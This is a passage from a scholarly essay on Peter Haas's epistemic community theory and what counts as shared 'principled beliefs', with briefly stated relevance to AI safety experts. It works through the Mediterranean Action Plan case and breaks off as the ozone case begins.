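# The principled-beliefs criterion of epistemic community theory and its application to AI safety

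## What an epistemic community is

An epistemic community is a network of experts who agree about how a problem works and why it matters, and who try to use their knowledge to influence policy. ("Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".) The idea comes from international relations, the study of how states deal with one another. Scholars use it to explain how a fairly small number of specialists can change a government's view of its own interests. Peter Haas gave the term its standard definition in *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He listed four things that the members share, the first of which is a set of moral beliefs.

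That first condition is hard to apply to artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI. AI ethics is a neighbouring field concerned with the moral and social problems of AI, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, often in systems already in use. Effective altruists try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and some have taken up AI safety for that reason. People with such different concerns may well recommend the same precaution, but it is not obvious that they share the kind of moral belief Haas had in mind.

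### Governments that do not know their own interests

Many theories of international relations assume that states already know what they want, such as security or wealth, and explain how they pursue it. Haas thought this a poor starting point for technical problems. An environment minister who does not know how a chemical moves through a river system, or how banning it would affect farming, has no settled interest to pursue yet because she cannot tell which treaty would serve her country.

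Haas took his account of uncertainty from the political scientist Alexander George. In George's sense, decision makers face uncertainty when they must choose without enough information about the situation, or without the general knowledge needed to predict the outcome of each option. Dunlop (2011) explains in *Epistemic Communities*, a handbook survey of the research that followed, that when officials are unclear about their own preferences, policymaking becomes more about learning than bargaining.

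Haas linked the problem to the growth of the modern state. Around 1950 there were 70 independent countries with about 850 ministries, roughly 12 each. By 1975 there were 140 countries with 2,500 ministries, nearly 18 each. Between 1972 and 1982, 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources. Such bodies had to regulate matters that few politicians understood, so they hired specialists and increasingly deferred to them.

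Some earlier writers had hoped that this would make policy more rational overall. Haas reviewed the record and found that governments were no more willing to give up autonomy on technical questions than on security, and that politics tended to decide the matter when the evidence was ambiguous and scientists had split into factions. He therefore makes a more limited claim, that experts can redirect a government when its officials are unsure what to do and the experts agree among themselves.

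### The four things members share

The members of an epistemic community are professionals with recognised expertise in some domain who can claim authority over the knowledge that policymakers need in it. They may come from several disciplines, and they can be economists or engineers as well as natural scientists. They need not meet formally or live in different countries. The communities that Haas and his colleagues studied had few members.

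To distinguish the four elements, suppose some chemists, water engineers and pediatricians all work on lead in drinking water.

First, the members of an epistemic community have what Haas calls "a shared set of normative and principled beliefs". These *principled beliefs* are about what is right, wrong or worth protecting, and they give the members a moral reason to act. The specialists in lead poisoning, for example, might all believe that no child should suffer brain damage so that a water company can save money on pipes.

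They also share *causal beliefs* about what produces the problem and what would reduce it. Members form these by analysing the practices that contribute to the problem, and then use them to work out what result each policy would have. Here the specialists believe that acidic water dissolves lead from old pipes, that the dissolved lead harms developing brains, and that new pipes would prevent much of the harm. The judgement that preventing the harm is worth the cost does not follow from these causal beliefs and belongs with the principled beliefs.

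*Notions of validity* are the community's own standards for deciding which claims count as knowledge. The lead specialists will accept a laboratory measurement of tap water if the technician followed an agreed procedure, but not a householder's word that the water tastes fine. Haas expected members who share these standards to still debate new findings, often intensely, and to reach a revised consensus. Outsiders may see that the experts have such standards without being able to apply them.

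The last element is a common *policy enterprise*, meaning the practices and policy aims to which members apply their expertise. Haas adds that they presumably do this because they think human welfare will improve as a result. Our specialists survey taps, draft schedules for replacing pipes and testify in favour of stricter limits.

To find out whether a real group fits this description, Haas advised researchers to identify the members first, for instance from the names that recur on lists of delegates to intergovernmental meetings, and then to establish what those people believe from their early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches and interviews. Causal beliefs are easier to establish when the experts use equations and models, since a researcher can check whether the key variables agree. Normative beliefs can't be checked this way, and Dunlop notes that they can be sensitive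 information, which is one reason most researchers have relied on documents and interviews to uncover them, though a few have used surveys.

### Uncertainty, interpretation, institutionalization

Haas described the way in which such a network comes to influence states as a sequence with three parts.

The theory starts with uncertainty. Two sorts matter most for cooperation between states. A state's success may depend heavily on what other states choose, or an action may have many consequences, only a few of which anyone can estimate. Officials do not always notice how little they understand, and often look for help only after a crisis or a failed policy. Sometimes a scientific discovery prompts them to do so once it reaches the news. Haas gives two reasons why experts can gain influence at such moments. Leaders cannot easily tell who their allies are or which strategy would keep them in power,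 so calculations of power give them little guidance. Established routines may also break down, leaving leaders little able to rely on habit.

Officials then need interpretation, meaning an account of how some physical or social process works, how it connects with other processes, and what would probably follow from each course of action. Raw data or a guess about what a rival government intends would not meet this need. Experts can supply such an account, and it carries their own outlook. They may tell a government directly where its interests lie, or describe the issue so that officials work out the interest for themselves. They may also draft the policies. Much of their influence comes from ruling options out, because politicians may never consider an option that experts have explained cannot work.

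Some officials who ask for advice have already decided what to do and want an expert to justify it, or to take the blame if it goes wrong. Haas accepts this, but points out that experts whom politicians bring in for these reasons sometimes move policy towards goals the politicians never intended. He also recognises that the experts' consensus can be mistaken, but he studies the political influence of their advice and leaves aside whether it is correct.

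The final part is institutionalization. Members of the community take up posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their views become part of routine practice. In the invented case, one of the engineers becomes head of the water regulator and the agreed test becomes the legal test. Decision makers in one state may then influence those in another, and the policies of several states converge. Haas thought that such cooperation could outlast the balance of power that first made it possible, because the institutions would continue to guide behaviour. The 1992 issue's closing essay, *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, treats these groups both as sources of new policies and as channels for spreading them.

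Each stage has limits, and Haas mentions several. How far states follow the experts still depends strongly on the distribution of power among those states. In his study of the economists behind the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, John Ikenberry found that experts could reach agreement only in areas well away from the main political fights. Better knowledge can also undermine cooperation. With international commodity agreements, new knowledge led the parties to conclude that there were no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed.

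### Where the term came from

Sociologists of knowledge used the phrase "epistemic community" before Peter Haas did. Burkart Holzner and John Marx used it for the very large community of people who share a faith in the scientific method. John Ruggie introduced it to international relations in 1975, in an earlier special issue of *International Organization*. *What Made John Ruggie's World Transformation Theory and Practice Hang Together* recounts that he edited the issue with Ernst Haas (a different scholar from Peter Haas). Ruggie borrowed the word "episteme" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault and used it for a dominant way of looking at social reality, with its own symbols and expectations. He defined an epistemic community as a set of roles that grow up around such an outlook. His usage was broad enough to cover the officials who represent states abroad and share assumptions about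 when cooperation is worthwhile.

Peter Haas narrowed the idea to specific groups of experts. In *Do Regimes Matter?*, Haas (1989) used it to explain why governments complied with the Mediterranean Action Plan, a joint programme against pollution of the sea. He described an epistemic community as a group of experts who believe in the same cause-and-effect relationships and share values that they want policy to serve. The concept therefore already combined knowledge with values three years before the four-part definition.

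The 1992 special issue applied the approach to a wider range of subjects. Its contributors studied five epistemic communities, in trade in services, nuclear arms control, whaling, food aid and the protection of the ozone layer. They also studied two groups that Haas called only "epistemic-like", the bank regulators and Ikenberry's post-war economists, partly to see how these differed from the other five.

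The term then spread much further than the method. Dunlop counted 638 articles, chapters and books from 54 disciplines that cite Haas's 1992 article, and found that few of them identified a community by its four shared beliefs. Most used the phrase as a metaphor for any group of experts who advise on policy. By that loose usage, AI safety experts who advise a government would qualify without anyone having to examine their beliefs.

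### Why the first element matters

Haas sorted the groups that take part in policymaking by two questions: do the members share principled beliefs, and do they share causal beliefs?

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, bureaucratic agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

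The top row separates experts from campaigners. Haas thought that an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence contradicted its causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. M. J. Peterson's study of whaling in the 1992 issue uses this difference to separate cetologists, the scientists who study whales, from both the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists who lobbied against it. Dunlop accordingly concludes that, for Haas, an epistemic community is distinguished by its causal beliefs and notions of validity. These do distinguish it from campaigners, but not from the other group in the left-hand column, which also has a body of agreed knowledge and differs only in its values.

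According to Haas, members of a profession may share an approach to causes and a consensus about the facts, but they lack the shared normative commitments of an epistemic community. Professionals take their ethical standards from a code of conduct for the whole occupation, while an epistemic community takes its standards from its principled approach to a particular issue. Haas also expected members of an epistemic community to tend to choose projects and allies that match their values, whereas professionals seldom limit themselves to such work. He expected their shared beliefs to help them resist pressure to tell powerful people what they want to hear.

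Haas uses economists as an example. Economists as a whole are a profession, but a subgroup such as the Keynesians, who bring their preferred views and ideas to a definite set of projects, may be an epistemic community within it. The same test applies to AI experts. If they agree on how advanced systems could cause harm and how to check such claims, but share no principled beliefs, they are a discipline or a profession in Haas's terms, however often governments consult them.

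## What Haas meant by normative and principled beliefs

Haas never defines the word "principled". In his four-part definition he says only that the first set of beliefs supplies "a value-based rationale for the social action of community members". A lead-poisoning specialist's conviction that no child should suffer brain damage from tap water counts because it is her reason for testifying about pipes. A moral opinion that she shares with her colleagues but that has no bearing on their work, such as a dislike of hunting, would not count. For a more precise definition, readers have to piece together remarks from different parts of the article, and those remarks do not all support the same interpretation.

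The phrase "normative and principled" probably describes one requirement. Near the end of the article, Haas writes "principled (normative)", using the second word to explain the first, and when discussing his grid of groups he explains "causal and principled" as "analytic and normative". Elsewhere he writes of "normative commitments", "normative objectives" and "principled values" without any sign that he means different things by them. So there is little reason to look for shared norms and shared principles separately.

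### World views, principles and causes

In *Ideas and foreign policy*, a collection of studies on how beliefs affect what governments do, Goldstein and Keohane (1993) sorted beliefs into three kinds. World views, the broadest kind, include religions and the modern confidence in science, from which people take their picture of the universe and their place in it. Principled beliefs are standards for telling right from wrong and just from unjust. Causal beliefs are much the same as Haas's. In the same book, Kathryn Sikkink treats human rights as a principled idea. For example, the belief that a government may not torture its prisoners is a claim about right and wrong, and someone can hold it whether or not she thinks torture yields useful information.

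People often defend a principled belief by appealing to their world view, but a world view seldom determines which principle to hold. Goldstein and Keohane observed that the same world view can support opposed principles. Christians who campaigned against slavery and Christians who defended it both quoted scripture.

In what may be the most demanding sentence in his article, Haas writes that members of an epistemic community "share the same worldview (or episteme)" and in particular the four aspects of it that he had already listed. If he meant "worldview" in Goldstein and Keohane's later sense, the chemists and pediatricians who work on lead would have to agree about religion, which would not guarantee that they agreed about lead.

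Haas almost certainly meant something narrower. The word "episteme" is Ruggie's, and the sentence comes where he explains how his own usage differs from Ruggie's. He says he is working at a lower level of abstraction, with actual people, whose outlook other groups need not share. His definition also lets members come from various disciplines and backgrounds, which would be strange if he expected them to agree about everything important.

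Still, he calls the four shared beliefs "aspects" of the worldview, so the worldview presumably includes more than these beliefs, though it is hard to tell how much more. He also writes that the ideas a community passes on reflect "a particular political vision". In a footnote he says only that an epistemic community is somewhat like a paradigm in the broad sense used by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, the whole constellation of beliefs, values and techniques that a scientific community shares.

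Another of Haas's footnotes helps to distinguish moral beliefs from causal ones. C. Everett Koop, the US surgeon general for most of the 1980s, personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. He may well have shared the politicians' moral view, but he would not substitute it for medical evidence. The same footnote mentions a Catholic priest, trained in carbon dating, who offered evidence against the claim that the shroud found in Turin was Christ's. He shared a world view with many of the people who revered the shroud but disagreed with them about a matter of fact. Haas tells both stories to show that experts can resist social pressure on their science. They also give reason not to infer what an expert thinks is true from what she thinks is right, or the reverse.

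### Standards that come from the issue

Haas contrasts professional codes with a "principled approach to the issue at hand", which suggests that principled beliefs concern a particular issue rather than professional conduct in general. An engineer's code of conduct forbids her to approve a design she has not checked, whether it is for a sewer or a cinema. The code does not specify how much lead a city may leave in its drinking water, so if she and her colleagues believe the city should leave none, whatever the cost to the water company, they did not learn this from the code.

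Professions have moral aims. Haas repeats the sociologists' definition of a profession, which includes an orientation towards service along with a code of conduct and barriers to entry. Yet his grid puts professions with the groups that share causal beliefs but lack shared principled ones. If a general wish to serve the public counted as a shared principled belief, professions would have one and would not belong there. So, at least in this passage, he must mean beliefs more specific than an intention to do good.

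Several groups of natural scientists shared some causal beliefs and policy concerns with the epistemic community that worked on Mediterranean pollution, and allied themselves with it. Haas treats them as allies rather than members because they did not share the community's "full array" of normative and causal beliefs.

Haas's example of an epistemic community within a profession is the Keynesian economists. They follow John Maynard Keynes in holding that unemployment can persist because people and firms spend too little, and that a government can correct this by spending more or taxing less. The example is of limited help because Haas does not say which of their views is a moral one.

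Keynesians seem to differ from other economists in their causal beliefs. A critic of Keynes could care just as much about unemployed people but believe that public borrowing will increase unemployment. The principled belief that Keynesians share might be, for instance, that governments have a duty to prevent mass unemployment even if doing so causes some inflation. An economist who accepted all the Keynesian equations but denied this duty would then fall outside the community. This is a reconstruction, however, and Haas may have had some other value in mind.

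His later work doesn't fill the gap. In *Learning to Learn* (1995), an article on how international organisations improve their programmes, he and Ernst Haas again give Keynesian economists as an example of an epistemic community, alongside atmospheric scientists. In the body of the article, they describe the members of such communities as like-minded professionals who generally accept "a common causal paradigm", but they don't mention common values.

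In 1992 Haas called the economists behind the Anglo-American settlement only "epistemic-like". Ikenberry later wrote about them in a chapter of Goldstein and Keohane's book, and its title describes their work as Keynesian "new thinking". Sharing Keynesian ideas was apparently not enough for Haas to count them as a full epistemic community, but he does not explain in the introduction whether they lacked a shared value or something else.

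### Interests and solidarity

A group can also act together because its members want the same thing for themselves. In the second grid of his diagram, Haas sorts groups by whether they have common interests and whether they have an agreed body of knowledge. Most groups stay where they were in the first grid, but bureaucratic coalitions, which shared neither principled nor causal beliefs, now join the interest groups and social movements. Officials from several agencies who all want to protect their budgets can cooperate for years without thinking that anything is right or wrong. An epistemic community, by contrast, applies its causal knowledge to a policy enterprise "subject to their normative objectives", Haas writes.

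One way to tell principled belief from self-interest is to ask what an expert would recommend if she stood to lose by it. Suppose the specialists who want new pipes also run the laboratory that the city pays to test its water, and new pipes would end the contract. If they still ask for the pipes, the fees can't be their reason. Haas reasons similarly when he says that collaboration between people in different countries who share a policy agenda but no material interest would strongly suggest a transnational epistemic community. The test can't rule out principled belief, however, because experts who gain from their own advice may still believe in it.

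Haas sometimes uses "interests" to mean moral aims rather than something opposed to principles. He writes that members' solidarity comes partly from "shared interests", which rest on "cosmopolitan beliefs of promoting collective betterment". By "cosmopolitan" he presumably means concerned for people whatever country they live in.

The phrase is very broad, since collective betterment could be the aim of a vaccination campaign or a free-trade treaty. It fits poorly with the "principled approach to the issue at hand" that he had written about a page earlier. Perhaps he thought of the broad belief as the reason for the narrow one, so that members want to improve everyone's lot, and for lead this means protecting children from brain damage. He doesn't say so, however, and the narrow belief doesn't automatically follow from the broad one. Someone with the same cosmopolitan wish could prefer to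 spend the money for the pipes on mosquito nets in countries with malaria.

He also traces solidarity to shared aversions. Members are reluctant to deal with policy agendas outside their common enterprise or to invoke policies based on explanations they reject. Although the passage is about normative beliefs, these aversions are closer to a scholar's dislike of leaving her subject or arguing from bad science than to a moral objection to cruelty or injustice.

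Haas goes further in a footnote to his definition, where he says that members are bonded by their belief in the truth and applicability of particular forms of knowledge, and does not mention values. His grid still requires principled beliefs, though the footnote alone would make them seem optional. Without them, an epistemic community would fall into the same cell as a profession.

### Human welfare

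Haas mentions human welfare in the fourth part of his definition, on the policy enterprise, and not in the first, on normative and principled beliefs. He qualifies the mention with "presumably", which makes it a guess about the members' motives and would be an odd way to state a condition of membership.

At the end of the article, Haas also allows that members of any knowledge-based group may share a policy enterprise, and says that an epistemic community has principled and causal beliefs in addition. This suggests a second argument against treating benevolence as enough. If an ordinary profession can have policy aims because its members want to improve human welfare, that wish cannot be what makes a group an epistemic community. This inference combines two passages that Haas did not connect, but it agrees with what he says about professional codes.

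Emanuel Adler put welfare in a different part of the definition, the normative beliefs. His study in the same special issue, *The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler 1992), examined the American experts whose ideas on nuclear arms control led to the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Its first footnote gives what Adler presents as the definition used throughout the issue. Members have "a common set of normative beliefs about what will benefit human welfare", to which he adds "in such a domain". The added phrase limits these beliefs to the community's field, so two people who agreed about the good life but had never thought about missiles would not qualify.

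This wording is a problem because what will benefit people is partly a question about causes. An arms controller who says that a limit on missile defences would benefit humanity is relying on a forecast of how the Soviet Union would react, and also judging that the lower risk of war is worth the loss of protection. A colleague who rejects her conclusion might dispute either the forecast or the judgement, but only a dispute over the judgement would be about values.

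In the same footnote Adler lists four shared elements, much like Haas's, and the first is "shared consummatory values and principled beliefs". A consummatory value is something people want for its own sake. Sharing such values seems to require more than agreeing about what would be beneficial. Two strategists could both believe that a treaty would benefit humanity, one because it might save lives and the other because it would protect the independence of small nations. They would satisfy the phrase about welfare, but they probably would not share consummatory values.

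Hughes (2024) explains the concept in Adler's words in *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, a book chapter on how climate change became a political issue. She keeps the looser half of his footnote, the normative beliefs about human welfare, but leaves out the consummatory values. A reader who met the concept there could reasonably conclude that experts need only agree, within their field, on what would benefit people.

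### A sentence that mixes fact and value

Experts rarely state their principled beliefs separately from their causal ones. Suppose a specialist in lead pollution tells legislators, "This pollutant is dangerous." This sounds like a report of a measurement, but only part of it is. Her causal belief might be that the amount of lead in the city's water will lower the average child's score on an intelligence test by two points. Whether her colleagues accept that belief depends on their notions of validity, such as whether they trust studies that follow children for several years.

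"Dangerous" adds that the loss is serious enough to give someone a reason to prevent it. A second specialist might accept the figure of two points but think it too small to justify digging up every street. He shares her causal belief but has a different view of what is worth protecting. A third might share her principled belief that even a small loss to a child is unacceptable, but suspect that the study mistook the effects of poverty for those of lead. Yet the second and third specialists could both tell the committee that they do not consider the pollutant dangerous.

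People can also agree that the lead is dangerous without sharing her principle. The water company's lawyer may say so because of the company's interests, since he expects it to lose a lawsuit. An inspector may say so because the reading is above the legal limit and his professional code obliges him to report it. Somebody else made the value judgement when they set that limit. None of these people has revealed a world view by calling the lead dangerous. A religious specialist and an atheist could both call it dangerous for the same immediate reason, but explain differently why a child's mind matters.

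Hughes describes a real statement of this kind. In 1987 a workshop at Bellagio in Italy brought officials from environment departments and members of campaigning organisations into the discussion of climate policy. The workshop concluded that governments needed policies to keep rises in temperature and sea level within "tolerable rates", and suggested a temperature limit of 0.1°C per decade. What happens to a coast or a forest at that rate is a causal question, but whether the result is tolerable depends on whose losses one counts and how much weight one gives them. The group also calculated how far emissions would have to fall, and suggested cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 66 percent. That calculation is causal too, so someone who saw only the 66 percent figure could easily miss the value judgement behind the temperature limit.

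Haas knew that expert advice mixes principled and causal beliefs. He writes that the involvement of scientists gives policy a "veneer of objectivity and value neutrality", although the decisions still settle who gets what and at what cost. The researcher therefore has to separate the two kinds of belief, which the experts may never have done themselves. For the same reason, experts' agreement on a word such as "dangerous" or "tolerable" is weak evidence that they share a principle. A researcher would need to know what they would say if the facts were different or if prevention cost more.

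### What the 1992 text leaves undecided

The contrast with professions gives fairly good support for the view that principled beliefs concern the issue on which the community works, but it doesn't show how specific those beliefs must be. "No child should suffer brain damage from tap water" and "public health should come before company profits" are both about the issue in some sense. Specialists who agree on the second may disagree about the first once they learn what it would cost to remove the last traces of lead. Haas does not say whether members must also agree on how to weigh their principle against their other values.

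Haas also does not explain what happens when a community's moral beliefs change, though he expected a community to withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermined its causal beliefs. If half of the lead specialists came to think that a loss of two points was acceptable, his account would be consistent with saying either that they had left the community or that the community no longer existed.

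The largest gap in Haas's account is whether members of an epistemic community must share the reasons behind a principle. On a strict reading, they must share both the principle and the reasons for it, which Haas's remark about a shared worldview supports. On a middle reading, they need only share the principle about the issue, which fits his phrase "principled approach to the issue at hand". On a weak reading, a general wish to improve human welfare is enough, which fits "collective betterment". He never considers two experts who accept the same principle for different moral reasons, so he leaves open whether they would belong to the same community.

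## The values shared by Mediterranean pollution experts

A group of ecologists, who study how living things depend on one another and on their surroundings, formed the core of the epistemic community in Haas's 1989 study of the Mediterranean. If principled beliefs concern a particular issue, this case should include some.

The experts worked on the Mediterranean Action Plan, which the coastal states adopted in 1975 under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Frantzi (2007) describes the plan's parts in a doctoral thesis, *Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*. The legal part is the Barcelona Convention of 1976, a general treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of pollution. The first two covered dumping from ships and aircraft and emergencies such as oil spills. In 1980 the states added one on pollution from land, which reaches the sea through pipes,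 rivers and the air. The plan also has a research programme, MED POL, which monitors the water, and a planning programme, which studies how coastal economies affect the sea.

### Governments that changed their minds

Haas followed the plan from 1972 to 1987 in *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990). All the coastal states wanted a cleaner sea, but they disagreed deeply about which pollutants to control and who should pay, according to Le Prestre's (1991) account of the book in a French review essay, *Facteurs de progrès en coopération internationale pour l'environnement*. Industrial and developing countries also disagreed about whether to limit the pollution each source released or the amount the water could contain. Some African governments worried that foreign research near their coasts would weaken their claims to the seabed. A few suspected that one UN oceanography programme was a cover for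 finding places to hide submarines.

Algeria was hostile to the plan in the early 1970s. Many officials from developing countries resented negotiating with a North they regarded as exploitative, and according to *Do Regimes Matter?* this resentment was much stronger than any shared dislike of a dirty sea. After a UN mission to Algeria and Tunisia in 1972, a consultant described harbours as "evil smelling places", some with gas and oil bubbling to the surface, but the Algerian government ignored these early reports. Yet by 1983 Algeria had ratified the plan's controls on pollution from land, which applied to the industries it was building.

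Haas wanted to know why governments complied with the Mediterranean Action Plan. He interviewed more than ninety people, worked through UN archives and collected government publications. He found that compliance was strongest where ecologists and marine scientists had gained administrative power. The plan had brought these experts into government or strengthened their position there, and they then turned their governments towards new objectives.

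He also considered other explanations. Algeria was becoming less dependent on France, the obvious country to have pressured it into complying. France's share of Algerian imports fell from 32 to 23 percent, and its share of Algerian exports from 22 to 13.4 percent. Public pressure seems a poor explanation for Israel, where a 1979 study counted only four small environmental groups. It is harder to dismiss for Algeria, where people on the coast were alarmed after zinc killed shellfish at Ghazaouet in 1975 and pollutants from pulp and paper production killed fish at Mostaganem a year later. Algerian officials might have responded to these incidents even without help from ecologists.

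By contrast, Haas reports that ecologists in the United States had little access to decision makers. In 1983 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, proposed a treaty with Canada on acid rain, and the White House ignored him.

If Haas is right about the new objectives, the experts' values mattered as well as their knowledge. *Do Regimes Matter?* distinguishes two kinds of learning. A government may find a better means to an end it already has, as when it cleans up a beach to bring back tourists, or it may recognise a new end, such as keeping the sea healthy where no tourist goes. Experts could bring about the first kind with causal knowledge alone, but the second requires someone to persuade the government that the new end is worth pursuing.

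### What the ecologists wanted to protect

The best clue to the ecologists' values is the Barcelona Convention's definition of pollution. Haas contrasts this definition with narrower ones from other disciplines. Under the convention, people pollute the sea when they put substances or energy into it, directly or indirectly, with harmful effects. These effects include harming living resources, endangering human health, interfering with fishing and other activities at sea, making water less fit for use, and causing the loss of amenities such as a pleasant beach.

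The convention defines pollution broadly. A doctor concerned only with infectious disease would count sewage near a bathing beach but not warm water from a power station, even if it drives fish away. An engineer who works on tanker safety might count spilled oil but not pollution carried by rivers. The convention counts all of these, so a government that accepts its definition has to look at its farms and factories as well as its ports.

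Part of this breadth comes from causal beliefs. Whether pesticide sprayed fifty miles inland ends up in fish is a question for chemists and biologists. Someone who thought it didn't would leave farms out of the treaty, however much she cared about fish. Haas says the ecologists shared specific causal models as well as a general faith in the scientific method.

The rest of the definition depends on values. By including amenities, for instance, it treats a beach covered in tar as a loss that governments should prevent, even if the tar harms nobody's health.

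The ecologists' principled belief was probably close to the view that the Mediterranean should stay fit for the creatures in it and the people who use it, and that governments have a duty to stop whatever spoils it, including their own industries. This is reconstructed from the definition and what the experts worked for. This belief is about as specific as the belief that no child should suffer brain damage from tap water, and much more specific than a wish to improve human welfare.

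The definition still leaves room for different values. Most of the harms it lists are harms to people or to things people use, and even "living resources" suggests fish as food. An ecologist who thought that marine life mattered for its own sake could accept the definition, and so could one who cared only about fishermen. The definition also provides no way to weigh harm to the sea against other concerns, although Algeria's dispute with the plan was largely about such weighing. An Algerian minister could agree that dead shellfish were a harm and still think that the zinc works was worth it.

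One episode from the 1990 book suggests that some of the plan's promoters had an aim that did not depend on their causal beliefs. UNEP officials knew that currents did not carry pollutants from one side of the Mediterranean to the other. But they wanted an agreement covering the whole sea, and Le Prestre relates that they smiled and nodded when others called the pollution a common problem. If they had wanted a joint treaty only because each country's waste was reaching the others, they would have had no reason to keep quiet. They may have thought that the whole coast deserved protection, whoever was polluting it. But UNEP was a new organisation that could gain a lot from a successful treaty, so ambition would explain their silence just as well.

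### The scientists who were only allies

In a footnote to his 1992 article, Haas mentions the natural scientists he counted as allies of the ecologists but not as members of their community. The footnote accompanies his statement that members of epistemic communities and of professions often form short-term alliances based on common research and concerns.

A scientist could easily have joined such an alliance without sharing the ecologists' values. *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* (Kütting, 2000) reports that the region had almost no marine science when the plan began, and the first phase of MED POL mainly set up research centres and trained scientists. A chemist who wanted a better laboratory could join the programme, measure mercury in fish and support stricter limits on it without holding any view about governments'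 duty to protect the sea. Her measurements would be as useful to the ecologists as those of a chemist who shared their values.

The footnote shows that working together for the same policy did not make someone a member, and that Haas was willing to exclude qualified scientists who sided with the ecologists. It is weaker evidence about values, because he does not say which part of the community's "full array" of normative and causal beliefs these allies lacked. Perhaps they cared about the sea as much as the ecologists did but used a different model of how pollutants spread. He also does not say how much of the array a scientist needed to share.

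Haas's 1989 study found the strongest compliance where ecologists *and marine scientists* had administrative power. If some of those marine scientists were allies of the community rather than members, their governments complied under the influence of people who did not fully share its beliefs. The finding would then show that having pollution experts in government matters, but it would be weaker evidence on whether those experts need common values.

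### How Haas knew what they valued

In the notes to his account of the ecologists' beliefs in *Do Regimes Matter?*, Haas cites a 1950 textbook on human ecology, a reference work on world resources, two intellectual histories of ecology, the Barcelona Convention and an article comparing definitions of marine pollution. He cites no interviews there, though he later recommended them as one source for establishing a community's beliefs. He had many interviews for the Mediterranean, and people who had worked on the plan may well have told him why they cared about the sea.

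The books show what ecologists in general tend to think, but they can't show that a particular official in Athens or Algiers thought it. Using the convention as evidence of the ecologists' beliefs is circular, because Haas uses those beliefs to explain why governments adopted broad controls on pollution. If the evidence for the beliefs is the broad definition of pollution that the governments adopted, the explanation assumes part of what it needs to show.

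A treaty is also a poor record of any one group's values because many groups shape it. The plan's Priority Actions Programme, for instance, was supposed to put the planning work into practice. Kütting quotes a description of its priority as reducing "existing socio-economic inequalities among Mediterranean states" rather than ending environmental damage. The programme more likely had this priority because the poorer states wanted something in return for their cooperation than because the ecologists cared more about poverty than about the sea.

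Haas's comparison between countries partly avoids this circularity. He identified where the experts held power and then looked at what governments did there, so the compliance he was explaining was not his only evidence that the experts mattered. He later recommended this method to others, along with comparing the periods before and after a community became active. But his comparison tests the influence of the group as a whole. Where ecologists ran the environment ministry, the government gained their values, causal models and technical skill together. To isolate the effect of the values, he would have needed a country whose ministry employed equally skilled scientists who cared little about what happened to the sea, and he doesn't report one.

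Self-interest is also difficult to rule out. Strong pollution controls give an environment ministry more staff and its scientists more work, so scientists who believed in controls mostly stood to benefit from them too. A scientist who called for controls before any such jobs existed would be better evidence of conviction. By 1980 Ali Bakalem was presenting studies of industrial pollution on Algeria's own coast at international workshops. This may have taken some courage, but the studies describe sources of pollution, and his motives can't be inferred from them.

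Later retellings have made the claim vaguer. Plan Bleu's *Building the Mediterranean future together* (2018) repeats Haas's account that the Mediterranean Action Plan arose partly from scientists who "shared common convictions". Plan Bleu is one of the plan's own centres. The phrase could refer to convictions about what is right or about facts, such as where the mercury comes from, and a reader can't tell which the scientists shared.

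### What happened after the plan was in place

Scholars have since disagreed sharply about how well the plan worked. Kütting considers it a political success that did not improve the sea to the same degree. The protocol on land-based pollution listed substances that states should eliminate or restrict, but it set no emission limits and did not specify how or when they would do so. A government could therefore comply without giving up much, which weakens compliance as evidence that its ministers had come to care about the sea.

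Kütting also argues that MED POL's research had little effect on policy. Governments took the protocol's lists of substances largely from European Community law and from a similar body for the north-east Atlantic. Some of her evidence comes from Haas's own book. Thirteen research projects had been agreed by 1976, but scientists completed only two, and France blocked funding for studies that might have weakened its position in the talks on land-based pollution. Haas therefore knew that governments could keep experts away from inconvenient questions even in the plan's early years, when he thought the experts were most influential.

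The most direct test of his theory on later events is Frantzi and Lovett's *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?* (2008). They attempted a statistical analysis of MED POL's environmental data, studied the plan's policy documents and scientific publications, and interviewed scientists. They concluded that the theory explains how the plan was formed but not how it was operating by the time of their study. Frantzi also found in her thesis that the plan had become less effective since its early years.

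Haas's account of the 1970s could still be right, since the people who start an institution need not be the ones who run it thirty years later. The ecologists may also have kept their shared values but retired or lost the attention of ministers. The plan itself widened its aims in the 1990s, when it turned towards sustainable development, which tries to combine economic growth with environmental protection. Kütting describes the "value base" of the planning programme as the belief that growth and environmental improvement are fully compatible. But that is mostly a causal belief, and an economist who was indifferent to the sea could hold it.

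In *Exploring discourses on international environmental regime effectiveness with Q methodology*, Frantzi, Carter and Lovett (2008) used a more direct measure of the views of people who knew the plan. They interviewed 25 people, including members of the secretariat, academics and campaigners, and drew 294 statements from the interviews. They then asked the interviewees to sort 44 of these statements. Researchers using Q methodology look for groups of people who sort the statements in similar ways. The study found four distinct views of what it means for such an agreement to be effective.

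These people were judging the plan's success rather than saying what they thought worth protecting, and many of them would not have belonged to Haas's community. Yet all of them had worked on the plan or knew it well, and they disagreed about what would count as success. A similar exercise with the ecologists of 1975, using statements about the sea, industry and the duties of governments, could have shown whether they shared the values Haas attributed to them.

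## The values shared by ozone experts

The experts in Haas's ozone study asked governments to restrict a family of chemicals years before anyone had shown that the chemicals did harm. Several explained publicly why they thought this was right, so their values are easier to examine than those of the Mediterranean ecologists.

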